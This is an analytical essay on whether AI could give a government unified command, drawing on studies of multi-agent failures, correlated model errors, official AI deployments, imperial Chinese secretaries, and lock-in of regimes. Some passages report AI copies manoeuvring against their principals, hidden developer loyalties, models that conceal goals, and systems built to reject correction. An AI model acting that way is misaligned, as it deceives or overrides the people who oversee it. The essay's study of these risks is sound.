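Suppose a government installs copies of one model in its finance and health ministries. The government spends 100 billion dollars a year on health, which keeps the waiting list for operations steady at one million people, and each extra billion would pay for 50,000 more operations. The finance minister instructs her copy to hold health spending to 97 billion. The health minister instructs his copy to cut the waiting list to 800,000 within a year, which would take 104 billion.

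The copies could avoid much of what slows such disputes, because they could use the same records and make the same forecasts, and neither would have to exaggerate. Within minutes they might discover that hospitals could save 2 billion dollars by buying cheaper versions of the same drugs, which would narrow the gap between the ministries from 7 billion to 5 billion. Better information can't close the remaining gap, because the copies already agree on the facts and only their orders conflict.

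If ministers told their copies to get their way, the copies might manoeuvre to do so. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail because they are unreliable from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals at the expense of the whole. For example, the health ministry's copy could schedule most of the year's operations before the autumn, so that the money ran out early and the finance minister had to choose between paying more and closing hospitals.

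The government could instead tell the copies to split the difference, which would give health 99.5 billion. But the health minister would then have a reason to ask for more than he needed. If he changed his target to a waiting list of 700,000, he would raise the midpoint by a billion dollars, even though the country's health hadn't changed. Soviet factories asked for extra materials for much the same reason.

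The dispute ends only when someone with authority over both ministries decides how much each target matters. In this example, one operation costs 20,000 dollars. If the leadership thinks an operation is worth more than that, the health ministry should get its money. Otherwise, the finance ministry should keep it. Once the copies know how much the leadership values an operation, either can work out the answer without a meeting.

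A government with 100 targets has 4,950 pairs that could conflict (100 × 99 ÷ 2). It could settle all of these conflicts by giving each target a value on a single scale, which takes only 100 values. AI staff could apply those values in every office, more consistently than any cabinet has. Somebody would still have to choose the values and revise them when circumstances changed. Politicians usually avoid doing this openly because it means telling voters how many school places they would give up for a hip operation.

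A ruler might try to avoid the problem by giving every copy the same instruction, such as to weigh everything as he would. This would help where his priorities were clear, but elsewhere the copies would have to guess them. Their guesses might differ because one copy would mostly read about patients and the other about interest payments. He would also no longer have anyone whose job was to make the best case for the hospitals or for the taxpayer.

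### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have tested whether several AI agents can work together on one task. The agents in these experiments mostly shared a goal, so the results show how well agents coordinate when the people they act for are not in conflict.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven popular systems in which agents divide up work such as writing software. Human experts read the agents' conversations to find where things went wrong. The systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into badly specified tasks, misunderstandings between agents and poor checking of results.

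In one case, a supervising agent told another to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent had read that the service required a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask why the logins were failing. The failure rates are out of date, since most of the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, which much better models have since replaced. But communication problems have not disappeared. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies these problems in a new way and notes that one failure can have several interacting causes.

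*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment comparing ways to organise a team of agents. It covered 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had about the same total computing budget as an agent working alone. In centralised teams, one agent split up the task, handed out the parts and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals until they agreed. The table gives the average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

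| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information online | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Teams of agents did far better than single agents at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only a third agent did necessary work. Across all the tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average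 than single agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues explain that a lone agent keeps everything in one memory, whereas a team has to compress what each member knows into messages and loses some of it. Reports passed through a hierarchy lose information in the same way, and the teams had this problem even though the agents in each team ran on the same model. The copies Patel describes might avoid it by exchanging their internal representations directly, but the teams in the experiment communicated in words.

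Central checking limited the spread of mistakes. When agents worked separately and the system simply combined their answers, errors multiplied 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times in decentralised teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

Much government work is easier to coordinate than Minecraft. An office can decide a million benefit claims in parallel because one claim rarely affects another. Programmes such as the one in Oakland are harder, since people can't start training for jobs in a hangar until somebody has agreed to build it. A government might also give its teams far larger budgets than the experiment allowed. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay guessed that all the AI computing clusters in the United States could run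 the equivalent of tens of millions of workers. If that is roughly right, the clusters could staff an executive branch of 3 million, though other employers would also want to use them.

### Mistakes that copies share

A leader who doubts one official's advice can ask another. Asking a second copy of the same model is much less useful, because it will tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by having ten copies of a small model bet on the right answers to 50 questions. The average correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always go wrong together. N agents are worth about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters.

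The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million copies would add almost nothing, since the limit at that correlation is 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43. When Begin and colleagues varied the number of agents from 5 to 40, accuracy stayed about the same. Part of the correlation came from training models to give the kind of answers people prefer, which made their mistakes more alike. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing two companies' models reduced it to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

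These were small models, and the questions came from a set designed to catch common misconceptions, so copies of a better model might share fewer errors on ordinary government work. But larger studies also find that models make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

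Shared errors can shut the same people out everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm. Someone misjudged by one employer can usually try another, but that would help much less if every employer, or every government office, made the same mistake.

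*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. The study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, and the errors of careful human forecasters would also be somewhat correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree a great deal even if neither influenced the other, so whether they agree too much depends on what one compares them with.

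### What governments have installed

The American government publishes a list of its uses of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to include uses they were planning, testing or running, and uses they had retired. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt. The combined list, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) reports that 1,818 of them were in use or in a trial.

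The total is about 70% higher than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came from new ways of counting, as at NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects. The list also has serious gaps. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that it leaves out DOGE's uses of AI, and that more than 85% of the deployed uses with the greatest effect on people lack some of the required information about how agencies limit the risks. Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) also criticises the lack of transparency.

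Most of the entries have little to do with one another. They include a voice assistant for a veterans' call centre, software for small satellites and a program that sorts reports of threats for the FBI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude, together less than 4% of the list. According to Brookings, large agencies account for 76% of the uses, while 11 small agencies have 60 between them.

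General chatbots have spread more evenly among the big agencies. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, told a conference that more than three quarters of these agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. He also suggested using AI to check that agencies' work was consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". FedScoop notes that the health department already has tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. These are modest versions of the presidential model that Rozenshtein imagined. They also suggest that common instructions matter more for unity than a common model does, since departments can enforce the same order with different software or use Copilot to write opposing memos.

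Shared platforms could give the centre more control, because a central office can withdraw a tool from many agencies at once. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, opened USAi, a site where agencies can try several companies' models. The Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, that December. In February 2026 the General Services Administration announced that it was removing Anthropic's models from USAi, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

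The company DeepSeek released its model R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, and within weeks many Chinese cities and districts were running copies on their own servers. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI employees" that would correct documents and pass on residents' requests. Futian's copy has the same weights as one in another city, but Futian's officials use it with their own files. The installations may even have strengthened local governments, since each gained a capable assistant that the central government does not run.

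To reduce this duplication, two central agencies in Beijing issued guidance in October 2025 that encouraged governments to share models and told counties, in principle, to use the computing power and models of higher levels of government instead of building their own. This is a step towards central control, though such instructions can take a long time to have an effect, as data-sharing rules did. Governments in both countries are moving towards a few models and some shared platforms, but neither country has anything close to a single system that pools what all its copies learn and gives them one set of aims.

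### Buying from several suppliers

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A government that ran on one AI model could fail in the same way. An attacker could also exploit the same weakness in every copy at once. If a sentence hidden in a letter made one copy approve a false benefit claim, it would probably work on the copies in every other office too.

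*Misalignment by design*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, warns that AI would let the state repeat its mistakes on an unprecedented scale. This is true, but uniform mistakes are also easier to fix. When a model misreads a rule, engineers can correct every copy in an afternoon, provided that someone notices the mistake and wants it fixed. Correcting 10,000 officials who had each misread the rule in their own way would mean finding and retraining them all.

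Under American guidance on buying AI, agencies should avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. How much this protects them depends on how they use the systems they buy. If the tax office buys from one company and the police from another, a fault in one company's system won't stop both agencies, but each agency still relies on a single model. One system can catch another's mistakes only if both assess the same decision.

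Suppose a benefits office receives 10 million valid claims and its model wrongly refuses 100,000 of them, or 1%. The office then adds another company's model with the same error rate, and refuses a claim only if both models would. If their errors were independent, only 1,000 people would wrongly lose their benefits. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 50,000 would. The second model would still be worth having, but it would help far less than the office might expect from a different company's product. The office could measure the overlap by testing both models on real claims.

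If a government buys AI from several companies, a president who wanted an obedient workforce would need more companies to cooperate, and one of them might object or warn the public. But a company that objects is also easier to replace, as Anthropic found. Having several suppliers protects citizens best when they have all built in the same legal limits, or when none can quickly take over another's work.

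Systems from different makers may also interpret the same order differently, which is a drawback for a ruler. An army of identical robots would move together, but one hidden flaw could stop them all. Using robots from three suppliers would make the army harder to disable, but its commanders would need more time to check that all the robots had understood an order the same way.

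## Who would direct a unified system

An army of robots or a civil service of AI agents would still need somebody to give the orders, even if every robot or agent understood them the same way. If the agents make every decision by one set of instructions, whoever writes them decides what the government does. People who used to fight over budgets and appointments would have good reason to fight over the instructions.

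### The posts worth fighting over

Somebody has to write the system's standing instructions, including how much each aim counts. Engineers choose the examples and rewards used to train it, which shape what it does when the instructions don't cover a case. Somebody also holds the passwords and keys needed to change the system, read its records or shut it off. A government that once had three million officials might have a few dozen people in these posts.

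A small change to the instructions could matter more than winning an argument in cabinet. In the dispute between the finance and health ministries, someone could raise the value the instructions put on an operation from just below its cost to just above it. The hospitals would then get the disputed 5 billion dollars, and would keep getting it until someone lowered the value. A health minister who used to argue for money every autumn would have to influence only that one number, and so would drug companies, doctors' unions and anyone else who stood to gain.

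Posts like these can carry more power than they appear to. In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made Stalin its general secretary, a job several of his rivals regarded as clerical. It let him influence appointments throughout the party, and within a few years many officials owed their careers to him. An engineer who decided which users could edit an AI system's instructions would have a similar advantage and might not need years to use it.

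A ruler with reliable AI soldiers might stop counterbalancing his generals, but he would have to worry about the engineers. He can't do their work himself and probably can't judge it. An obvious precaution is to require at least two people for every change to the system. Suppose he has ten engineers, each with an independent 5% chance of being disloyal. If any engineer can change the system alone, there is a 40% chance that there are enough disloyal engineers to make a change. That chance falls to 9% if every change needs two people, and to about 1% if it needs three.

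The real risk would be higher, because plotters recruit one another. Dividing the work among teams also brings back some of the bargaining that AI was supposed to end. If one team writes the instructions, another trains the system and another tests it, each can hold up the ruler's changes and ask for something in return. He would have far fewer people to divide than rulers do now, but each could do him much more harm, because an engineer may only have to edit a file, whereas an officer who turns against him has to bring a battalion along.

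### Who might end up in command

Forethought thinks the people most likely to seize power with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced systems. A head of state has the most direct route, since he can openly demand that the government's AI obey him. But in lecture notes on dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that almost all dictators have had to share power in practice, because a dictator who ignored other powerful people risked a coup. He names Stalin's Soviet Union, North Korea under the Kims and Hitler's last years as the cases closest to one-man rule.

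A faction might control the system at first, such as ministers and security chiefs who share the access rights. They would have to agree in advance on what the system should do when they disagreed. Any member who gained the others' access rights could rule without them, so each would have a reason to try before someone else did.

The company that built the system might secretly keep control of it. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty, in which AI appears to serve the law and society while advancing the interests of a small group. A whole workforce could consist of copies of a few systems, so corrupting those few would corrupt all of it. Forethought worries most about company leaders who have replaced their own employees with obedient AI, because nobody would be left to notice. Those leaders could also have the AI build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems. Researchers have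 already made models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which shows that people can plant such behaviour, but not that anyone has done so in a government's systems.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that, for now, a company that openly refuses the state can lose its place as a supplier. A company with a secret loyalty would comply until it was ready to refuse. A government that had dismissed its officials would then find it much harder to switch the system off.

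Forethought's proposed safeguards would divide command. They include buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would also share their most capable systems with several independent groups and protect those systems even from their own executives. A government that followed this advice would give up the single point of command that the strong claim requires.

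The system itself might also end up in charge. A commenter on Forethought's report argued that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, the plotter would already have pushed aside the people who could have stopped it. A ruler who lawfully replaced his staff with AI would run the same risk. A ruler can also lose command without any person or AI trying to take it.

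### The emperor's secretaries

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu uses imperial China to explain how this happens. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. Chinese emperors had the final say on everything, but they couldn't observe a vast territory or read every document it produced, so they depended on people who chose, summarised and answered documents for them. It takes a ruler far more effort to check what he receives than to accept it, a difficulty Niu calls a verification gap. The ruler therefore mostly accepts it, and power passes to whoever prepared it, which Niu calls "chancellorization".

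In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao now knew who would contradict him, and he later had them prosecuted. From then on the officials were too frightened to tell the emperor the truth.

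After a great rebellion in the 750s, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, they could show him a report of famine only after he had approved a military campaign.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor to keep all executive power for himself, which left him to do the chancellor's work. During eight days in 1384 he received 1,660 documents covering 3,391 matters, or more than 400 matters a day. The dynasty came to rely on secretaries who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the proposal in red ink or write his own reply. Approving was much easier, so the secretaries' proposals usually became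 the decisions.

Niu finds a modern counterpart for each of these. Training that makes a model flatter its user resembles Zhao Gao's test, software that picks which files a model reads resembles the eunuchs' work, and a fluent draft resembles the secretaries' slip. A president who relied on all of this could make very few of the decisions, even while signing every order.

Niu's evidence that control is already passing to software comes mostly from lower levels of government. The Dutch tax authority used software to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could review a flagged file, but in practice they could hardly ever override the flag. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice. The case shows clerks deferring to software, but it does not show a head of government losing control of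 the state.

### How well the comparison holds

Zhao Gao and the Tang eunuchs used force as well as paperwork. Zhao Gao forced the emperor to kill himself soon after the incident with the deer. The Tang eunuchs commanded the palace army, murdered at least one emperor and chose several others. The Ming secretaries are therefore the best evidence that drafting alone confers power, but they had less power than their slips suggest. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of them, ran the government in the 1570s while the Wanli emperor was a boy. After Zhang died, the emperor stripped him of his honours and seized his family's property. Wanli later left documents unanswered and posts vacant for years, and his secretaries could do little about it.

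Some rulers also found ways to check what they were told. Emperors of the Qing, the next dynasty, had provincial officials write to them in sealed letters that bypassed the secretaries. This worked well for emperors who were willing to spend their evenings reading the letters.

AI could make it easier for a ruler to check the summaries he receives. He can have another company's system summarise the same files, or plant a few reports whose contents he knows and see whether they reach him. But models share many of their mistakes, so both summaries might leave out the same thing. An AI system could also be harder to replace than a secretary, whom an emperor could replace the next day, because a government with no other staff could not do without its system even for a week.

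A program that summarises files for a ruler may not want power as a chancellor does. If nobody designed its omissions, nobody gains the power the ruler loses, and government policy follows the program's quirks. If an engineer can adjust what the program leaves out, that engineer gains the power a chancellor would have had. This second case is the most worrying form of Niu's argument, because it would let a faction or a company take command without a coup.

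Niu also finds that, in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, as a government put more of its services online, the country became less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures the following year. The chance fell by about 10 percentage points with a rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1. The result is statistically weak and rests on only 80 observations. Niu concedes that the data can't distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that hides them. The database also includes failures of companies' products, so it is a poor measure of who prepares a minister's decisions.

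Niu's remedies would make it easier to check the system's work or harder to approve it without thinking. The system would list the documents it left out and explain why. In important cases, leaders would have to look at the evidence before approving a draft. A team independent of the developers would decide whether a system was ready for use, and every recommendation would come with a case against it. These measures would probably help, but they would also take up the leader's time and give other people the power to object. A ruler who wanted to stay in command would therefore have to accept a less unified government.

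### An insecure autocrat

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule by threats, but they can't imprison software or frighten it into confessing. They also depend on loyalty and sacrifice, which he thinks AI can only imitate. AI agents can cross borders and copy themselves, so even a state with strong security services is open to attack from abroad. And if AI makes workers redundant, the regime will have more discontented citizens to manage.

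Even if a program can't fear punishment, engineers can retrain it, restrict its access or delete it. Imitation loyalty would also be enough for a ruler if it never failed, and much human loyalty is imitation too, as Ceaușescu learned when he was overthrown in 1989. Veitch's point about punishment matters if AI agents have already escaped their engineers' control, because a ruler would then have very little control over them either. His point about redundant workers doesn't depend on runaway AI and is harder to dismiss, though people whose work nobody needs also have less leverage from striking.

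### The danger of AI that obeys

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich made nearly the opposite argument in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Many alignment researchers are trying to build AI that always tries to do what its operators want. Friederich thinks that such AI, if capable enough, would give its operators so much power that somebody would eventually use it to set up a lasting dictatorship or cause some other catastrophe. Even well-meaning operators may change once they have the power, and other people will one day replace them.

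Friederich borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between risks that come with a change and risks that last as long as a situation does. The risk from disobedient AI should shrink once engineers learn how to make AI obey, but the risk from obedient AI remains for as long as people have such AI. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century. But if better safeguards halved the annual risk every ten years, the total would never rise above about 18%. Friederich's conclusion that misuse is almost certain in time therefore assumes that societies won't keep reducing the risk.

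He considers letting only elected leaders use the most powerful AI, under strict rules. But he objects that the AI would not resist a leader who broke the rules, so it would resemble an army that put the leader's wishes above the law. He tentatively suggests that democracies build AI that serves no particular person. Many generations would develop it together, and it would have some independence, a little like a constitutional court.

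Deliberately giving an AI system aims of its own would make it harder for any ruler to take command, but the system could then refuse an elected government as well as a dictator. Its developers also might not know how far those aims went. Law-following AI is a more limited answer to the same problem.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Whoever took command might not keep it for long. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", extracts of which he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

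Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can hand power to successors who share the founder's beliefs. A country that keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world falls behind its rivals. If it lets them see freer and richer countries, they may lose faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and also world government, which would leave no freer country to compare it with. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, and admitted that this involved guesswork.

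Three regimes are a small sample, and North Korea fits the pattern badly. Power there passed from Kim Il Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011, and the regime stayed extremely repressive, although the grandson had gone to school in Switzerland. But North Korea has kept its people unusually isolated and has fallen far behind its neighbours, as one would expect from Caplan's argument.

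Succession remains a problem in China. According to Prospect magazine, Deng took over only after the arrest of Mao's widow and her supporters. He then introduced term limits and a more collective leadership to make later successions orderly, but Xi Jinping has ended both.

### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could remove most of the causes that have brought down governments. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Such systems would not age, and keeping copies in many places would let them survive accidents and assassins. Many coups succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside, but AI soldiers aligned with the regime would do neither, and a popular revolt would face overwhelming force.

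They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Many dictators lose power before they grow old. Caplan's emphasis on succession seems to fit rulers like Stalin and Mao, who had crushed their rivals and died in office. Immortality would help a ruler who was already that secure, but an ordinary dictator would gain more from an army that never rebelled.

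A system that never died might still change its aims as it learned. To prevent this, a regime could store the original version and, whenever a hard question came up, start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask it for a ruling. The regime could also reset its AI staff often, have unchanged copies supervise those with more experience, and put important questions to several copies at once. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting corrects random errors. It would not correct a mistake that all the copies shared.

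They suggest that a regime with complicated aims should have one central source interpret them for all other agents. If each agent kept its own version of the aims, the versions might slowly diverge until parts of the regime came into conflict. A central interpreter is a plausible remedy for fragmentation, but the whole regime would then depend on its judgment. A copy of the interpreter made in 2040 and woken in 2400 would have to learn so much that nobody could easily tell whether a surprising ruling reflected drift or good sense. A regime that feared drift enough could forbid new philosophical ideas, or even halt technological progress, to prevent such questions from arising.

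Finnveden and colleagues assume that people can solve the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability. They also assume that the regime starts with unchallenged military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it, so a dictator with strong neighbours would not qualify. They say that such a regime is feasible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that stopped changing could achieve it. They are less sure that AI would stay aligned. They add that people could use the same methods to preserve democracy or basic rights.

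*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also warns that AI could preserve an oppressive regime for millennia, though the organisation doesn't think this particularly likely.

A ruler who wanted his order to last forever would have to limit his own power over it. If he could rewrite the system's instructions, so could anyone who later obtained his access rights, and they could undo everything he had done. To prevent that, he would have to make the system reject changes from his heirs, and from himself if he changed his mind.

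## From a united government to a controlled society

A government whose staff all followed one set of instructions would still have to control everybody who doesn't work for it. It would have to find out what people do, decide what to forbid and enforce those bans. Past regimes needed a great many officials and helpers to do this, and the population could hide, bargain, leave or refuse to work.

### The labour of watching people

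In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. That was roughly one full-time staff member for every 180 people. China would need almost 8 million full-time staff to match that ratio.

Even the Stasi could watch only some people closely. If each East German spoke 15,000 words a day and an officer could read 120,000, one officer could keep up with eight people, and reading everyone's conversations would have taken 2 million officers. A language model that cost one dollar per million words could read them all for about 90 million dollars a year. That price is an assumption, but even at ten times the price, the model would cost far less than the officers. Similarly, Bullock and colleagues note that police now tend to look through camera recordings after somebody reports a crime, whereas AI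 could watch every camera all the time.

Acting on what the software finds takes more people. If it flagged one East German in a thousand each week, and each case took an officer two days to investigate, the work would occupy 6,400 officers. Flagging one person in a hundred would occupy 64,000, most of the Stasi's full-time staff. AI could do some of the checking, but until robots can make arrests, people will still have to.

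The Stasi also used informers for things a microphone can't do, such as spreading rumours inside opposition groups until the members stopped trusting each other. AI agents could do this online under false names, but they can't yet go in person to a prayer meeting in somebody's flat.

Some early surveillance that was reported as automated relied heavily on human work. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), citing the New York Times, describes Chinese billboards that displayed the faces of jaywalkers, which people had found by sorting through photographs. Police also wore glasses with face recognition, but the glasses could identify only people who stood still for several seconds. The Chinese government gained from exaggerating what the technology could do, since people who believe that a camera recognises them will behave as if it does.

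Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, and Rozenshtein puts the accuracy of the best systems above 99.9%. But if one face in a thousand produced a false match, a concert crowd of 60,000 would still produce 60 false matches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI might become good at detecting lies, which would help an authoritarian government find dissenters. Lie detection would solve much of the dictator's dilemma if it were reliable, but otherwise the police would end up pursuing people who were just nervous.

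### Enforcing every law

Rozenshtein thinks cheap surveillance would make existing laws much harsher. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than anyone could enforce. Police and prosecutors choose which breaches to pursue, so they can show mercy, and the Supreme Court generally won't review a decision not to enforce a law, because agencies have limited resources. If software could detect every breach, officials would no longer have to let most of them go. A president could then claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully allowed complete enforcement, or even required it.

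Legislators also set penalties on the assumption that most breaches would go unpunished. Suppose the fine for speeding is 500 dollars and a driver speeds twice a week. If police catch one speeding trip in a hundred, the driver pays an average of 520 dollars a year. If cameras catch every trip, the driver pays 52,000 dollars a year.

Most drivers would slow down long before that, and the legislature could lower the fine. Bullock and colleagues give the real case of Tesla, which had to change its self-driving software in 2022 because it let cars roll slowly past stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Bullock and colleagues fear that complete enforcement could be oppressive, but they also expect it to expose bad laws and push legislatures to change them. That expectation seems right for a democracy, where thousands of angry drivers can vote, but a dictator would hear fewer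 complaints and could ignore them.

Rozenshtein's main example is a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers millions of instructions, which they carry out without question. Finding these people would be easier than deporting them. In 2025 American immigration courts had more than 3 million pending cases and around 700 judges, or over 4,000 cases per judge. Software could draft the rulings, but the government would still run out of guards, cells and aircraft. It would have to choose whom to deport first, so enforcement would stay selective even if the system found everyone.

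Many punishments don't require a judge or a prison. A government can take a fine from a bank account, cancel a driving licence or stop people from buying air tickets, as Chinese courts do with people on their list of debtors. AI could impose such penalties on millions of people at almost no cost, and they would be hard to escape if every government office applied them.

A state can't fully enforce rules that contradict each other. A food inspector might require a restaurant to keep washing its kitchen floor while a safety inspector requires the floor to be dry. Human inspectors overlook a little water, but a system that enforced both rules would fine the restaurant whatever it did. AI could probably find such contradictions quickly, but somebody would still have to decide which rule to change, and the two inspectors' ministries might each defend their own. Similarly, many American states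 license shops to sell marijuana, which federal law has long banned. That contradiction persists because voters and politicians disagree, which better software wouldn't change.

A ruler may prefer not to punish every offender. If he could detect every offence and his prosecutors obeyed him, he could prosecute selectively, as O'Keefe describes, even if the rest of his government were as divided as before.

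Better AI could also make enforcement fairer. Bullock and colleagues point out that the American tax authority audits many poor people who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rule-based program to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. More capable AI could check the complicated returns of the rich and excuse a poor family's trivial mistake.

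### What written rules leave out

The political scientist James C. Scott gave a deeper reason to doubt complete enforcement in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments can regulate only what they can identify and measure, so they give people surnames, register land and standardise farms and cities. Scott called this making society legible. He argued that the resulting plans always leave out most of what people do, and work only because people on the spot quietly depart from them.

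His evidence includes work-to-rule strikes, in which employees keep working but follow every rule exactly, so production slows or stops. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, workers went back to the company engineers' procedures, which they knew were slower than the methods they had worked out themselves.

Soviet agriculture depended on informal practice too. Families on collective farms grew food on small private plots, which took up a few percent of the farmland but supplied around a quarter of the country's farm output. They often fed their own animals with fodder stolen from the collective. Punishing every such theft would have reduced the supply of meat.

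AI might avoid part of this problem by learning informal practices. A system that watched the Caterpillar workers could have recorded their faster methods and added them to the rules. It could also ignore useful rule-breaking, as a sensible foreman does. But the centre would have to trust the system to judge which rule-breaking was useful, and farmers who knew it was watching might not experiment at all.

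Scott chose his cases from disasters, and some informal practices are just bribery or favouritism, which people would be glad to lose. He also shows that total control works badly, but not that it is impossible. He thought the worst disasters occurred when an authoritarian state imposed a grand plan on a society too weak to resist it. The population then suffers for the ruler's mistakes, and the ruler may carry on regardless.

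### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are about equally strong. They call the state Leviathan, after the book by Thomas Hobbes. A despotic Leviathan overpowers society, while an absent Leviathan can't keep order, protect rights or provide basic services. Liberty survives in the corridor between these two extremes. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if each keeps up with the other.

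Bullock and colleagues apply this to AI that matches skilled people at all mental work and think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that adopted it could watch its citizens more closely and leave decisions to a very small group. If private groups adopted it faster, the state could lose its authority instead. Criminals could launder money in ways officials couldn't follow, and rebels could coordinate attacks or interfere with elections.

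They describe a "legibility arms race" between states that try to see what people are doing and people who try to hide it. Electronic payments have made business in India easier to monitor and helped shrink black markets. But Bitcoin has given criminals a new way to move money, because its public list of transactions doesn't show who the owners are.

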